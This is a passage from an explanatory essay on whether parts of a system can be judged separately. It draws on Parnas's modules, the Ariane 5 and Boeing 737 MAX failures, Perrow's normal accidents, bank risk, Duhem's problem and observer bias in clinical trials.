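### Hiding the decisions that may change

The computer scientist David Parnas looked for a better way to make that decision. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. "Design of Bridges" also appears as "of Bridges Design" and "Bridges Design of", so a reader can find it under B.

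Most programmers would have made each step of the processing a module. One module reads the lines, others rotate, alphabetise and print them, and a fifth runs the other four in order. They all use the same tables in memory, so every programmer has to know how the tables are laid out. In Parnas's alternative, a separate module stores the lines. Another module can request, say, the third letter of the second word of line 12, and its programmer doesn't need to know where or how that letter is stored.

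The two designs could produce identical running programs, but they differ in how much work it takes to change the program. Parnas showed this with five decisions that were likely to change.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected if each is a processing step | Modules affected in Parnas's design |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | All | Line storage |
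| Packing characters four to a word of memory | All | Line storage |
| Storing an index of the rotations, not the rotations themselves | Rotation, alphabetising, output | Rotation |
| Alphabetising the whole list at once | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

Parnas concluded that it is almost always wrong to begin with a flowchart of the processing steps. He proposed that designers begin instead with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and design each module to hide one of them from the others. Programmers call this information hiding. By this standard, Parnas found a mistake in his own design, which specified the order in which the rotation module listed the rotations. The other modules did not need that detail, and it ruled out a version that produced the rotations already in alphabetical order. He also warned that frequent calls between modules could make the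 program much slower, unless a special tool combined their code before it ran.

Information hiding doesn't make line storage separable in Churchman's sense, because the best way to store the lines still depends on what the rest of the system is doing. Packing the characters tightly, for example, saves memory on a large job but wastes time on a small one. Parnas's design lets a programmer change the storage without breaking the other modules, but someone with an idea of the whole system still has to decide whether to change it.

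### How finely to divide a system

*The Modularity of Technology and Organisations* (Reinstaller, 2011) distinguishes modular systems from those that are only nearly decomposable. A modular system has design rules that specify what passes between its parts, so that people can replace one part without disturbing the others. Writing such rules can be expensive. IBM invested an estimated $5 billion in its System/360 computers, among the first strongly modular products, including at least $500 million for development. Finding the best division is also an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method stays fast as systems get larger, so in practice designers have to guess.

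*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulates what happens when a firm guesses wrong about which decisions belong together. The simulated firm makes 30 yes-or-no decisions, which form a nearly decomposable system of five groups. The firm divides the decisions equally among teams, which may not match the groups. In each period, every team picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it if that would improve the team's own results.

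With five teams, average performance levelled off at 0.680 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three or six teams did about as well. A single team had reached 0.663 after 100 periods and was still improving slowly. With 30 teams, performance fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575.

The earlier factory in which neither department was separable shows how too many teams can prevent progress. Suppose it orders weekly and produces in batches, for a score of 3. Purchasing finds that bulk orders would raise the score to 7, and the schedulers find that steady production would raise it to 8. If both switch at once, the score is only 4. Each department then sees that it could do better by switching back, but when both do, the score returns to 3.

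Ethiraj and Levinthal concluded that designers who are unsure should divide a system too little rather than too much. This held when firms could also copy better modules from one another, but not when copying was their only way to improve. They compared the result with Intel's design of its Itanium chip, which as many as 500 people worked on. When a manager first put the modules together in 1996, the chip was far too big to make economically. Later, when engineers sped up the signals in one module, they disrupted others.

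The simulation favours large teams, however, because every team can tell exactly how a change would affect its own decisions. A team in charge of all 30 decisions can therefore tell exactly how a change would affect the whole system, which no real team can do. The results are good evidence against dividing a system very finely, but much weaker evidence for giving all of it to one team.

### Proving that the parts fit together

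Even when a system is divided well, engineers need to know whether parts that work separately will work together. One way to prove that they will is assume-guarantee reasoning. For each part, engineers prove that if its input meets a stated assumption, its output meets a stated guarantee. If one part's guarantee satisfies the next part's assumption, they can connect the two without looking inside either.

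Guarantees about separate parts are harder to combine when the parts form a loop. Suppose component A keeps its output at or below 10 if its input is at or below 5, component B keeps its output at or below 5 if its input is at or below 10, and each component's output is the other's input. These guarantees don't prove that the outputs stay within their limits, because each guarantee applies only if the other component's output is already within its limit. For example, if A doubles its input and B halves its input, both meet their specifications. But if A's output is 100, B's is 50, which makes A's output 100 again. Both outputs are far too high, but neither component has violated its guarantee, because neither received an input in the range its guarantee assumes.

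The argument becomes sound if each guarantee lasts one step longer than its assumption:

- A's output is at most 10 at step 1, whatever its input. If its input has been at most 5 up to step n, its output is at most 10 up to step n + 1.
- B's output is at most 5 at step 1, whatever its input. If its input has been at most 10 up to step n, its output is at most 5 up to step n + 1.

Both outputs are within their limits at step 1. If they are within their limits up to step n, both assumptions have been true up to then, so both guarantees hold up to step n + 1. By induction, neither output ever exceeds its limit. The doubling and halving components meet the new conditions if they take one step to respond and their outputs start at or below 10 and 5 respectively.

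The same argument can't prove that something good will eventually happen. If two clerks each promise to send a file once the other's has arrived, both can keep their promises forever without sending anything.

Such proofs can also stop applying because of a small error. In Simon's building, slightly stronger links between rooms make the predictions only slightly worse. But if A's output reaches 10.1, the proof no longer guarantees any limit on B's output.

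### Security that disappears when parts are connected

Two parts can each have a property that the combined system lacks. In computer security, noninterference means that what people do with secret information has no effect on what unauthorised observers can see. In the 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy one version of this property, yet the system formed by connecting them may not.

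A coin-tossing machine illustrates the problem. It shows the result on a private screen, accepts a private answer of heads or tails, and then announces whether the answer matched the coin. Someone who hears only the announcement can't work out the answer, because either announcement is possible whatever the answer was. A program that holds a secret, yes or no, is then connected to the machine. It reads the screen and gives the matching answer if the secret is yes and the other answer if it is no. The program announces nothing, so it too is secure by itself. But when the two are connected, the machine's announcement reveals the secret, since "match" always means yes.

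The leak depends on feedback, because the result of the toss goes to the program and affects the answer that comes back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and found a way to connect them with feedback that also preserves it. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, used a stricter property called restrictiveness, which a combined system always has if its parts do. The coin machine lacks this property, because once the coin has landed, the private answer determines the announcement. Attackers have also exploited interactions between components to attack real web browsers and network protocols, according to SoS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, an overview from a network of security researchers.

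The cryptographer Ran Canetti took this approach much further in 2001 with universal composability, a definition of security designed to hold however protocols are combined. Designers first describe an ideal version of a task, in which a perfectly trustworthy helper does the work. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, the helper would receive the bids privately and announce only the winner. Designers must then show that for every attack on the real protocol, some simulated attack on the ideal version looks the same to any outside observer with realistic computing power. This observer, which Canetti calls the environment, represents everything else that might be running. It chooses the participants' inputs, sees their outputs and can communicate with the attacker throughout.

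The definition covers every such environment, so designers can use the protocol in a larger system as though it were the ideal helper, as long as the protocol doesn't share internal data such as keys with other protocols. Like Churchman's strong separability, the definition requires a property to hold whatever the other parts do.

Security this strong is harder to achieve. Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed in 2001 that two people with only an ordinary channel between them can't achieve it even for commitment, the digital equivalent of sealing a choice in an envelope and opening it later. They also need something like a random string of digits that both trust, and the protocol's security then depends on whoever produces the string.

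### The missing assumption on Ariane 5

Any of these proofs can fail in practice if the description of the interface omits an interaction. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the failure to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because this had let Ariane 4 crews restart an interrupted countdown quickly, but it had no use on Ariane 5. The function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed safely below the limit. Ariane 5 built up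 horizontal velocity five times as fast, and after 37 seconds the number was too large to convert.

The system's computer then shut down, as its specification required. The backup ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and identified seven variables that might cause one, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They thought the other three, including the one that failed, were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, which also didn't mention the limits on where the software could be used. The supplier could therefore meet the specification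 and still deliver a system that was unsafe on Ariane 5.

Testing the whole flight could have revealed the mistake. The engineers had planned to include the real inertial reference system in their simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use a software substitute. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought it risky to assume that testing the system separately, or using it on Ariane 4, had shown that it would work on Ariane 5.

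In assume-guarantee terms, the software worked only if horizontal velocity stayed low enough, but the interface did not include this assumption. Information hiding can make such an omission more dangerous if programmers hide a module's limits along with its methods. Parnas's line storage module had stated restrictions, and if another module violated them, control passed to an error routine written by the module's users, who knew how they were using it and could decide what happened next. On Ariane 5, the response was always to shut down. That makes sense after a random hardware fault, when the backup is probably healthy, but not after a design error that affects both computers.

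In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised better communication between equipment makers and system designers. The makers would report how their products behave, including when they fail, and the designers would tell them how the equipment would be used. Stating the velocity limit would have given engineers a good chance of preventing the Ariane 501 failure, but people can't include an assumption in an interface if nobody realises they are making it.

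### Shielding and the laws of science

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes a similar claim about science in *The Dappled World* (1999). She argues that nature behaves regularly mainly where stable parts work together in a stable arrangement, usually with some protection from outside influences. She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine, meaning one that produces laws. For example, a pendulum swings regularly in a closed case but not in a busy doorway.

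Cartwright borrows an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which the wind blows a banknote around a city square. Physicists can't predict where it will land, and she doubts that the laws of mechanics cover everything that happens to it. Her opponents think that those laws govern the banknote as much as they govern a falling stone, and that the calculation is just too complicated. Both sides can agree that a physicist who wants to predict the banknote's path should first move it out of the wind.

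But to shield something, people have to know what could disturb it. A physicist who puts a pendulum in a vacuum because air slows it down is relying on knowledge of how pendulums behave in air. This is a problem for anyone who thinks knowledge from inside the shield is useless outside it, though Cartwright's claim is more limited. She allows that parts can have stable capacities, such as the Sun's capacity to attract planets, that still matter when other influences are present.

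The solar system is also a nomological machine that nobody built. The Sun's gravity dominates the planets' motion, and other stars are so far away that astronomers can ignore them and still predict the planets' orbits very accurately. Simon could have used the same example, because planetary systems interact only weakly across the great distances between stars.

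## Whether a fault can be recognised and located from the part alone

Even a well-separated part will sometimes go wrong, and somebody has to notice. For Churchman, virtual separation depended on whether people could notice the fault "without having to study the entire system". They also have to find the cause, which may lie outside the part.

### What a control chart can detect

Churchman's example of judging a part by its own data was the control chart, a graph of successive measurements with an upper and a lower limit. The physicist Walter Shewhart invented it in 1924. All production varies a little by chance. The standards body ASTM (2016) calls the causes of this chance variation "common" and distinguishes them from "special" causes, such as a worn part. Inspectors use the chart to detect the special causes.

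The limits for the flour machine described earlier could have come from ten bags weighing 1,000, 1,002, 1,001, 999, 1,000, 998, 1,001, 1,000, 998 and 1,001 grams, which average 1,000 grams. The usual method, which NIST's *Individuals Control Charts* describes, estimates variability from the difference between each measurement and the next. The nine differences average 1.89 grams. Dividing by a standard constant, 1.128, gives an estimated standard deviation of 1.67 grams. The limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, at about 995 and 1,005 grams. If the next bag weighs 1,007 grams, the inspector stops the machine without needing to know anything about the rest of the factory.

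If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a single chart for a healthy machine gives a false alarm in about 27 of every 10,000 samples, according to Maghsoodloo. But a factory with 100 independent charts would get at least one false alarm in 24% of its rounds of measurement.

Small changes are harder to detect. SQC Online's *About Control Charts* gives the example of packages that should weigh 100 grams, with a standard deviation of 5 grams. For the average of ten packages, the limits are 100 ± 3 × 5/√10, or about 95.3 and 104.7. If the true average rises to 105, about 56% of samples cross the upper limit, so the inspector will probably detect the change within two samples. On a chart of single packages, the limits would be 85 and 115, and it would take 44 packages on average for one to cross them. Charts of single measurements are also poor at detecting gradual drifts, according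 to NCSS's *Individuals and Moving Range Charts*. Inspectors can also look for patterns, such as eight packages in a row above the average, but this causes more false alarms.

Even a perfectly sensitive chart can't show the inspector that the target is wrong, as with the supermarket's half-kilogram bags, or that a machine's normal variation is too large. If the law requires every bag to weigh at least 997 grams, about one bag in 27 from the flour machine is too light, even though the machine is running as it always has.

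Checking parts separately can miss a bad combination. Suppose a factory accepts shafts between 9.95 and 10.05 millimetres wide, and holes between 10.00 and 10.10. A shaft of 10.04 and a hole of 10.01 both pass, but the shaft won't go into the hole. An engineer can solve this by lowering the maximum shaft width to 10.00 and raising the minimum hole width to 10.01. Inspectors can then check shafts and holes separately, because the engineer chose the limits so that every accepted shaft fits every accepted hole.

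When a chart shows a problem, it doesn't identify the cause, so ASTM recommends other tools for that, such as flow charts and cause-and-effect diagrams. The flour machine might be overfilling bags because damp flour is arriving from the silo. Churchman's own description of quality control allows for a cause outside the machine, since his inspectors study the machine separately only until the alarm, then revise their picture of the system until they find the cause.

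### The alarms missing from Boeing's tests

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was high. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. On both flights, one angle-of-attack sensor gave readings that were far too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down in response. It did so more than 20 times in six minutes on the first, a Lion Air flight.

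NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing had pilots in a simulator face the hazard of MCAS moving the stabiliser when it shouldn't. They could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, act immediately to correct it and follow a memorised procedure. It classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

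The simulator reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the accident flights, the same fault also triggered alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed, but it did not analyse whether they acted correctly.

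The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from NASA and several countries' aviation regulators, found the same separation in Boeing's safety analyses. Nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. The analyses were spread across several documents, and Boeing had reused parts of them from an earlier 737 without evaluating them enough.

Boeing analysed only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which the sensor on one side stops working and the one on the other side gives false readings. This combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis after adding it. Boeing therefore never reassessed a single false reading, although MCAS had made it much more dangerous. Boeing also decided that repeated MCAS activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would fully correct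 each before the next. The *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

Regulation encouraged this way of working. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA's Changed Product Rule requires it to assess only the changed areas and any areas they affect, which is a legal form of virtual separation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification had followed the process, but that the process worked for discrete changes and did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors. Applying the rule requires knowing which areas a change affects, and finding that out may take much of the analysis that the rule is meant to save.

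The case supports Churchman, but it doesn't show that anyone had to study the whole aircraft. The left and right sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by as much as 59 degrees on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. Software that compared them could have detected the fault. The simulator tests would also have been much more realistic if Boeing had started with a false sensor reading and reproduced all its effects in the cockpit.

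### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems no amount of care will prevent every serious accident. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators don't expect or can't see, which Perrow called complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes if something fails. Several small failures can then combine before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

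A system must be both complex and tightly coupled to be this dangerous. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if two departments book the same lecture hall, someone can usually sort it out before the lecture.

Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument suggested too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor's core melted. The light had correctly shown that the signal had been sent, but the operators needed to know whether the valve had closed.

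Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage such a system well, because its complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, whereas its tight coupling requires them to carry out a fixed response immediately. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, disputed Perrow's main example in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001). Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers who understood the danger wrote warnings, but these never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Hopkins therefore concluded that the accident was foreseeable and blamed poor management. He also complained that Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, were too vague to measure, which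 makes it easy to attribute them to a system after it has had an accident.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, challenged Perrow's claim about organisations. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have few serious accidents for such hazardous work. Officers on a carrier normally follow a strict chain of command, but in an emergency the decision can pass to whoever knows most about the problem, even if that person is junior. This is good evidence that an organisation can combine discipline with local judgement, but weaker evidence that accidents are avoidable, because we would also expect a long run without a disaster if disasters were inevitable but rare.

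None of this helps someone judge the valve by itself. The warning that Hopkins thought should have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island came from another plant, where people had seen how the valve, the instruments and the operators behaved together.

### Whether safety belongs only to the whole

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, goes further than Perrow. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is a property of a whole system, so it makes no sense to ask whether a valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. A valve can be reliable by itself and still be unsafe. If a valve holds back poison gas and opens every time it receives a signal, a signal at the wrong moment will release the gas.

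NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, and that the software registered the resulting signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. On this account, no component broke, and the software met its requirements.

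Leveson's method for finding such hazards, STPA, starts with the accidents that the designers want to prevent. For each command in the system, analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it when it isn't needed, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for anything that could cause this. For MCAS, they would ask what could make it push the nose down when the angle of attack was normal, and a faulty sensor would be an obvious answer. (It is easier to ask the right question after two crashes.)

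An older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts instead from the components. Analysts list how each one could fail and then work out the consequences. If Leveson is right, FMEA should miss hazards in which nothing fails. But *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system and found similar results. The study suggests that analysts can find many of the same hazards with either method. It doesn't show that the parts can be judged alone, because it covered only one system and FMEA also looks at effects beyond the failed component.

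A more fundamental objection is that people can sometimes work out a property of the whole from facts about the parts. For example, they can calculate a room's volume from the dimensions of its walls and how they join, even though the volume isn't a property of any one wall. John Rushby proposed something similar for aircraft software in *Modular Certification* (2002). Developers would prove what each component does when its neighbours work normally and when they fail. Regulators could then approve much of the component before anyone had chosen an aircraft for it.

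Leveson is right that "safe" needs a context, but that doesn't mean people must always test the whole to establish safety. Rushby's approach still needs a correct list of the ways neighbouring components can fail, and somebody has to start with the aircraft to draw it up, much as Leveson recommends.

### Two banks that look safer separately

Inspecting each bank separately can give accurate results and still miss a danger. Suppose two assets each have an independent 10% chance of failing. At first, two banks own one asset each, and each bank fails if its asset fails. The banks then exchange half their holdings, so each owns half of each asset and fails only if both assets fail.

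| | Each bank owns one asset | Each bank owns half of both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that at least one bank fails | 19% | 1% |
| Chance that both banks fail | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the second bank fails if the first does | 10% | 100% |

A supervisor who inspects the banks one at a time will correctly report that each has become ten times safer, but neither bank can now fail without the other. The exchange was still a good idea, because it eliminated failures of a single bank and left the chance of losing both unchanged.

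A small change to the example makes the exchange more dangerous. Suppose that each asset has a 9% chance of losing 60% of its value and a 1% chance of losing all of it, and that a bank fails if it loses at least half of what it owns. With one asset each, the banks again fail 10% of the time, and both fail 1% of the time. After the exchange, both banks fail if either asset loses everything or if both lose 60%. The chance of this is

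1 − 0.99² + 0.09² = 0.028.

The exchange has cut each bank's chance of failure from 10% to 2.8%, but it has raised the chance that both fail from 1% to 2.8%. If the failure of one bank does 1 unit of harm to society and the failure of both does c units, the expected harm is 0.18 + 0.01c before the exchange and 0.028c after it. The exchange therefore increases expected harm if losing both banks is more than ten times as harmful as losing one.

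Beale, Rand and colleagues studied this conflict with more banks and assets in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). In their models, a bank reduces its own risk by spreading its money across assets, but if many banks do this in the same way, several are more likely to fail together. The paper recommends encouraging banks to diversify differently from one another. It also found that two numbers largely explain the expected cost of multiple failures: how exposed the banks are to risk, and how much their holdings differ. Regulators can calculate both from the holdings of individual banks, so they can still collect data one bank at a time, as long as somebody compares the results.

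Before the financial crisis of 2008, regulators paid much less attention to such comparisons. In *Financial Regulation, Credit Risk and Financial Stability*, first published in 2005, Goodhart noted that most effort had gone into improving how individual banks managed risk. Since the crisis, many countries have given a public body the job of watching the financial system as a whole, known as macroprudential supervision. One of its tasks is to find banks whose failure would do wide damage by itself. The two banks in the example might both be too small for that and still be dangerous together. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* calls such banks "systemic in a herd" and proposes separate rules for them.

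de Haan, Jin and Zhou (2019), in *Micro-prudential regulation and banks' systemic risk*, use a measure that divides a bank's contribution to the danger into its own risk and its link to the system. The first version of the example can be divided in a similar way. The chance of a joint failure is the chance that one bank fails multiplied by the chance that the other then fails too. Before the exchange, this is 0.1 × 0.1, and after it, 0.01 × 1. An ordinary inspection measures only the first number in each pair.

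Banks may also hide risks from their supervisors. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in a paper for the Boston Fed that every firm has an incentive to take more risk than others can identify. Each firm uses up a little of the system's resilience, as if it were a common resource, and nobody may notice until a crisis. Supervisors would still need to inspect each firm, because a better view of the system wouldn't reveal what firms had concealed.

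Firms' plans can conflict even when each plan is honest. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same shock in financial markets. Some funds expected to borrow more from banks, but the banks said they would be unwilling to lend more. A supervisor who read only a fund's plan could not have known this.

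### Finding which part is at fault

Detecting a fault may not be enough to locate it. When one part of an aircraft fails, every system that uses its output may raise an alert, even though those systems are working. FAA research from 1996, cited by the NTSB, found that the number and variety of these secondary warnings could make it hard for a crew to identify the original failure.

On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same sensor fault on the same aircraft. They noticed that the aircraft was pushing its own nose down, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. According to the NTSB, the captain then told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for another system. The false angle-of-attack reading had caused both alerts. The crew had recognised and controlled a dangerous fault, but nobody had traced it to the sensor by the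 time the aircraft took off again.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem thought that physicists could never locate a fault from a failed prediction alone. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), he pointed out that a prediction never follows from one hypothesis by itself. A physicist also has to assume that the instruments work and that the theories behind them are right. Suppose that hypothesis H and assumptions A and B together imply that a needle will point to 7. If it points to 5, at least one of H, A and B is false, but the physicist can't deduce which.

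Duhem thought physicists were more like doctors than watchmakers. A watchmaker can take apart a stopped watch and examine each piece until he finds the broken one, but a doctor can't take the patient apart and has to infer the cause from symptoms that affect the whole body. To decide which assumption to give up, physicists had to rely on what Duhem called good sense, which might take years to produce agreement.

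The philosopher Clark Glymour accepted that every test relies on other assumptions, but denied that this makes them all equally suspect. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), he described how scientists use one part of a theory to calculate a quantity from their data, and use that quantity to test another part. The test counts only if the data could have contradicted the part being tested.

Comparing readings from different parts of a system can locate an error, as an example with water pipes shows. Meter A measures 100 litres a minute entering a building, where the pipe divides into two branches. Meter B measures 60 in the first branch and meter C measures 30 in the second. The readings don't add up, but any of the three meters could be wrong, or there could be a leak before B or C. An engineer then adds meter D further along the first branch, where it reads 60, and meter E further along the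 second, where it reads 40. D matches B, and D and E add up to A. Only C is inconsistent with the other meters, so it is probably wrong. A leak wouldn't explain the readings, because the flow appears to increase between C and E. C could still be right if A and E both read 10 litres too high, but that would be quite a coincidence.

The engineer located the fault without looking inside any meter or knowing what people in the building use the water for. But she needed to know how the pipes connect, and she needed meters that fail independently. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus froze at similar angles soon after it left Bilbao. The flight computers relied on the two that agreed, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.

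The philosopher Deborah Mayo puts more weight on testing each possible error directly. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argues that scientists can divide a large question into smaller ones, such as whether an instrument is distorting the results, and test each severely. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false.

Mayo applies this to the 1919 solar eclipse, when British astronomers measured how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds for light passing the Sun's edge, and a calculation based on Newton's theory predicted 0.87. One telescope at Sobral in Brazil gave 1.98 and another, on the island of Príncipe, gave 1.61. A third, also at Sobral, gave 0.93. The astronomers set the third result aside because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted the mirror that fed light into the telescope.

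Duhem's problem arises here because an error in either Einstein's theory or the assumption about the mirror could explain the result of 0.93. Mayo argues that the astronomers had evidence against the mirror that did not depend on Einstein being right. The stars on the photographs taken with it were blurred, and the observers had noted a change of focus before anyone measured the deflection.

In *Relativity and Eclipses* (1980), Glymour and the philosopher John Earman questioned whether the astronomers had good enough grounds for giving the third telescope so little weight. The blurring showed that something was wrong with the photographs, but not how far it had changed the result. The objection is reasonable, because a test can show that an instrument is faulty without showing that the fault is large enough to explain a failed prediction. The astronomers gained some support in 1979, when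 researchers remeasured the rejected photographs with modern equipment and got about 1.55 arcseconds, with a margin of error of about a third of an arcsecond. This was consistent with Einstein's prediction but about two margins of error away from Newton's.

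## Whether a wider view makes evidence less objective

Boeing's simulator tests and the inspections of single banks missed dangers because the people running them saw too little of the system. Many researchers have the opposite worry, that people who see more of a system will report on it less honestly. Churchman summarized their belief as "the larger the system, the greater the risk of non-objective evidence". If they are right, his own advice to keep the whole system in view would make the evidence people need to follow it less objective.

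### Why people distrust evidence from large systems

Churchman suggested that the belief comes from the recent history of science. He had in mind mechanics and game theory. Game theorists begin with two players whose gains and losses always add up to the same total, and assume they can work out the best play without considering the players' other conflicts. This history may explain why people hold the belief, but it is a poor reason to think it true, because physicists start with one body to keep the equations simple rather than to avoid bias.

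A better reason is that a larger system has more people who could distort the evidence. Suppose each person who handles a report has a 2% chance of distorting it. If five people handle it, the chance that at least one distorts it is about 10%. If fifty do, it is 64%. But a large organisation can also afford to hire people to check the work. If checkers catch nine distortions in ten and add none of their own, the risk with fifty people drops back to about 10%. The risk therefore depends less on the size of the system than on what the extra people do.

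### Popper on large changes

The philosopher Karl Popper had another reason to distrust large systems. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against planners who wanted to rebuild a whole society at once. He preferred "piecemeal" reform, in which a government changes one institution at a time and compares the results with what it expected. If it changes the schools, the taxes and the police in the same year and crime falls, any of the three changes could have caused the drop.

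Popper also thought that sweeping reforms upset so many people that the planners have to ignore most complaints to get anything done. They ignore the reasonable complaints too, and never hear about their mistakes. This is closer to what Churchman had in mind, because the planners' wishes determine which evidence reaches them.

The argument about causes is weaker than it looks, because experimenters can change several things at once and still separate the effects, as the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in the 1920s. Suppose a farmer has eight similar fields and wants to test a fertiliser, a watering schedule and a new seed. Using or not using each one gives eight possible combinations, so the farmer tries a different combination in each field. Comparing the four fields that got the fertiliser with the four that didn't gives its average effect, and the same eight fields can be regrouped to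 find the average effects of the watering schedule and the seed. The design also reveals changes that work only together, like the two that would have taken the earlier factory from 7 to 8. Popper's government can't do this because it has only one country, although it could sometimes try different combinations in different towns.

Popper was also writing about how much to change, which is separate from how much to study. A government can change one tax and look for effects throughout the economy. Popper acknowledged that a piecemeal reformer might have an ideal society in mind.

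### Doctors who know which treatment a patient had

Clinical trials provide the most direct evidence on whether knowing more changes what observers report. In many trials, the people who assess the patients are blinded, meaning they don't know who received which treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The two assessors mostly saw the same patients, so differences between patients can explain little of any gap between their results.

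The review compared odds ratios from unblinded and blinded assessors. The odds ratio here is the odds of treatment failure in the group that gets the new treatment, divided by the odds in the other group, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times that of the blinded assessors, with a plausible range of 0.43 to 0.96.

Disagreement about very few patients can produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 100 people get a new dressing and 100 get the old one, and that a blinded assessor finds 30 unhealed wounds in the first group and 50 in the second. The odds ratio is (30/70)/(50/50), or 0.43. An unblinded assessor who counts eight of those 30 wounds as healed, but otherwise agrees, gets (22/78)/(50/50), or 0.28. That is 0.66 times the blinded figure, although the two assessors disagree about only 4% of the patients. Hróbjartsson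 and colleagues calculated that reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients in the real trials would have removed the gap. The unblinded assessors were more optimistic about both groups, recording 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups.

The same group then looked at outcomes that assessors score on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, analysed 16 trials with 2,854 patients and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 68%. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 14% to 230%. The largest gap came from a trial of a wrinkle filler, in which blinded assessors found a benefit of 0.47 standard deviations and unblinded assessors found 1.57. Some of this gap may be due to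 the blinded assessors using photographs, while the unblinded ones, who were the doctors who had given the treatment, saw the patients in person.

Later work has mostly supported these findings. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) cites a third comparison, of how long patients went before some event, in which the unblinded assessors' ratio was 0.73 times the blinded one. *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues), a 2025 update, brought the total to 66 trials and 9,451 patients. The average exaggeration was 29%, and it was greatest in industry-funded trials and in trials of non-drug treatments.

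### Why a larger study found no effect

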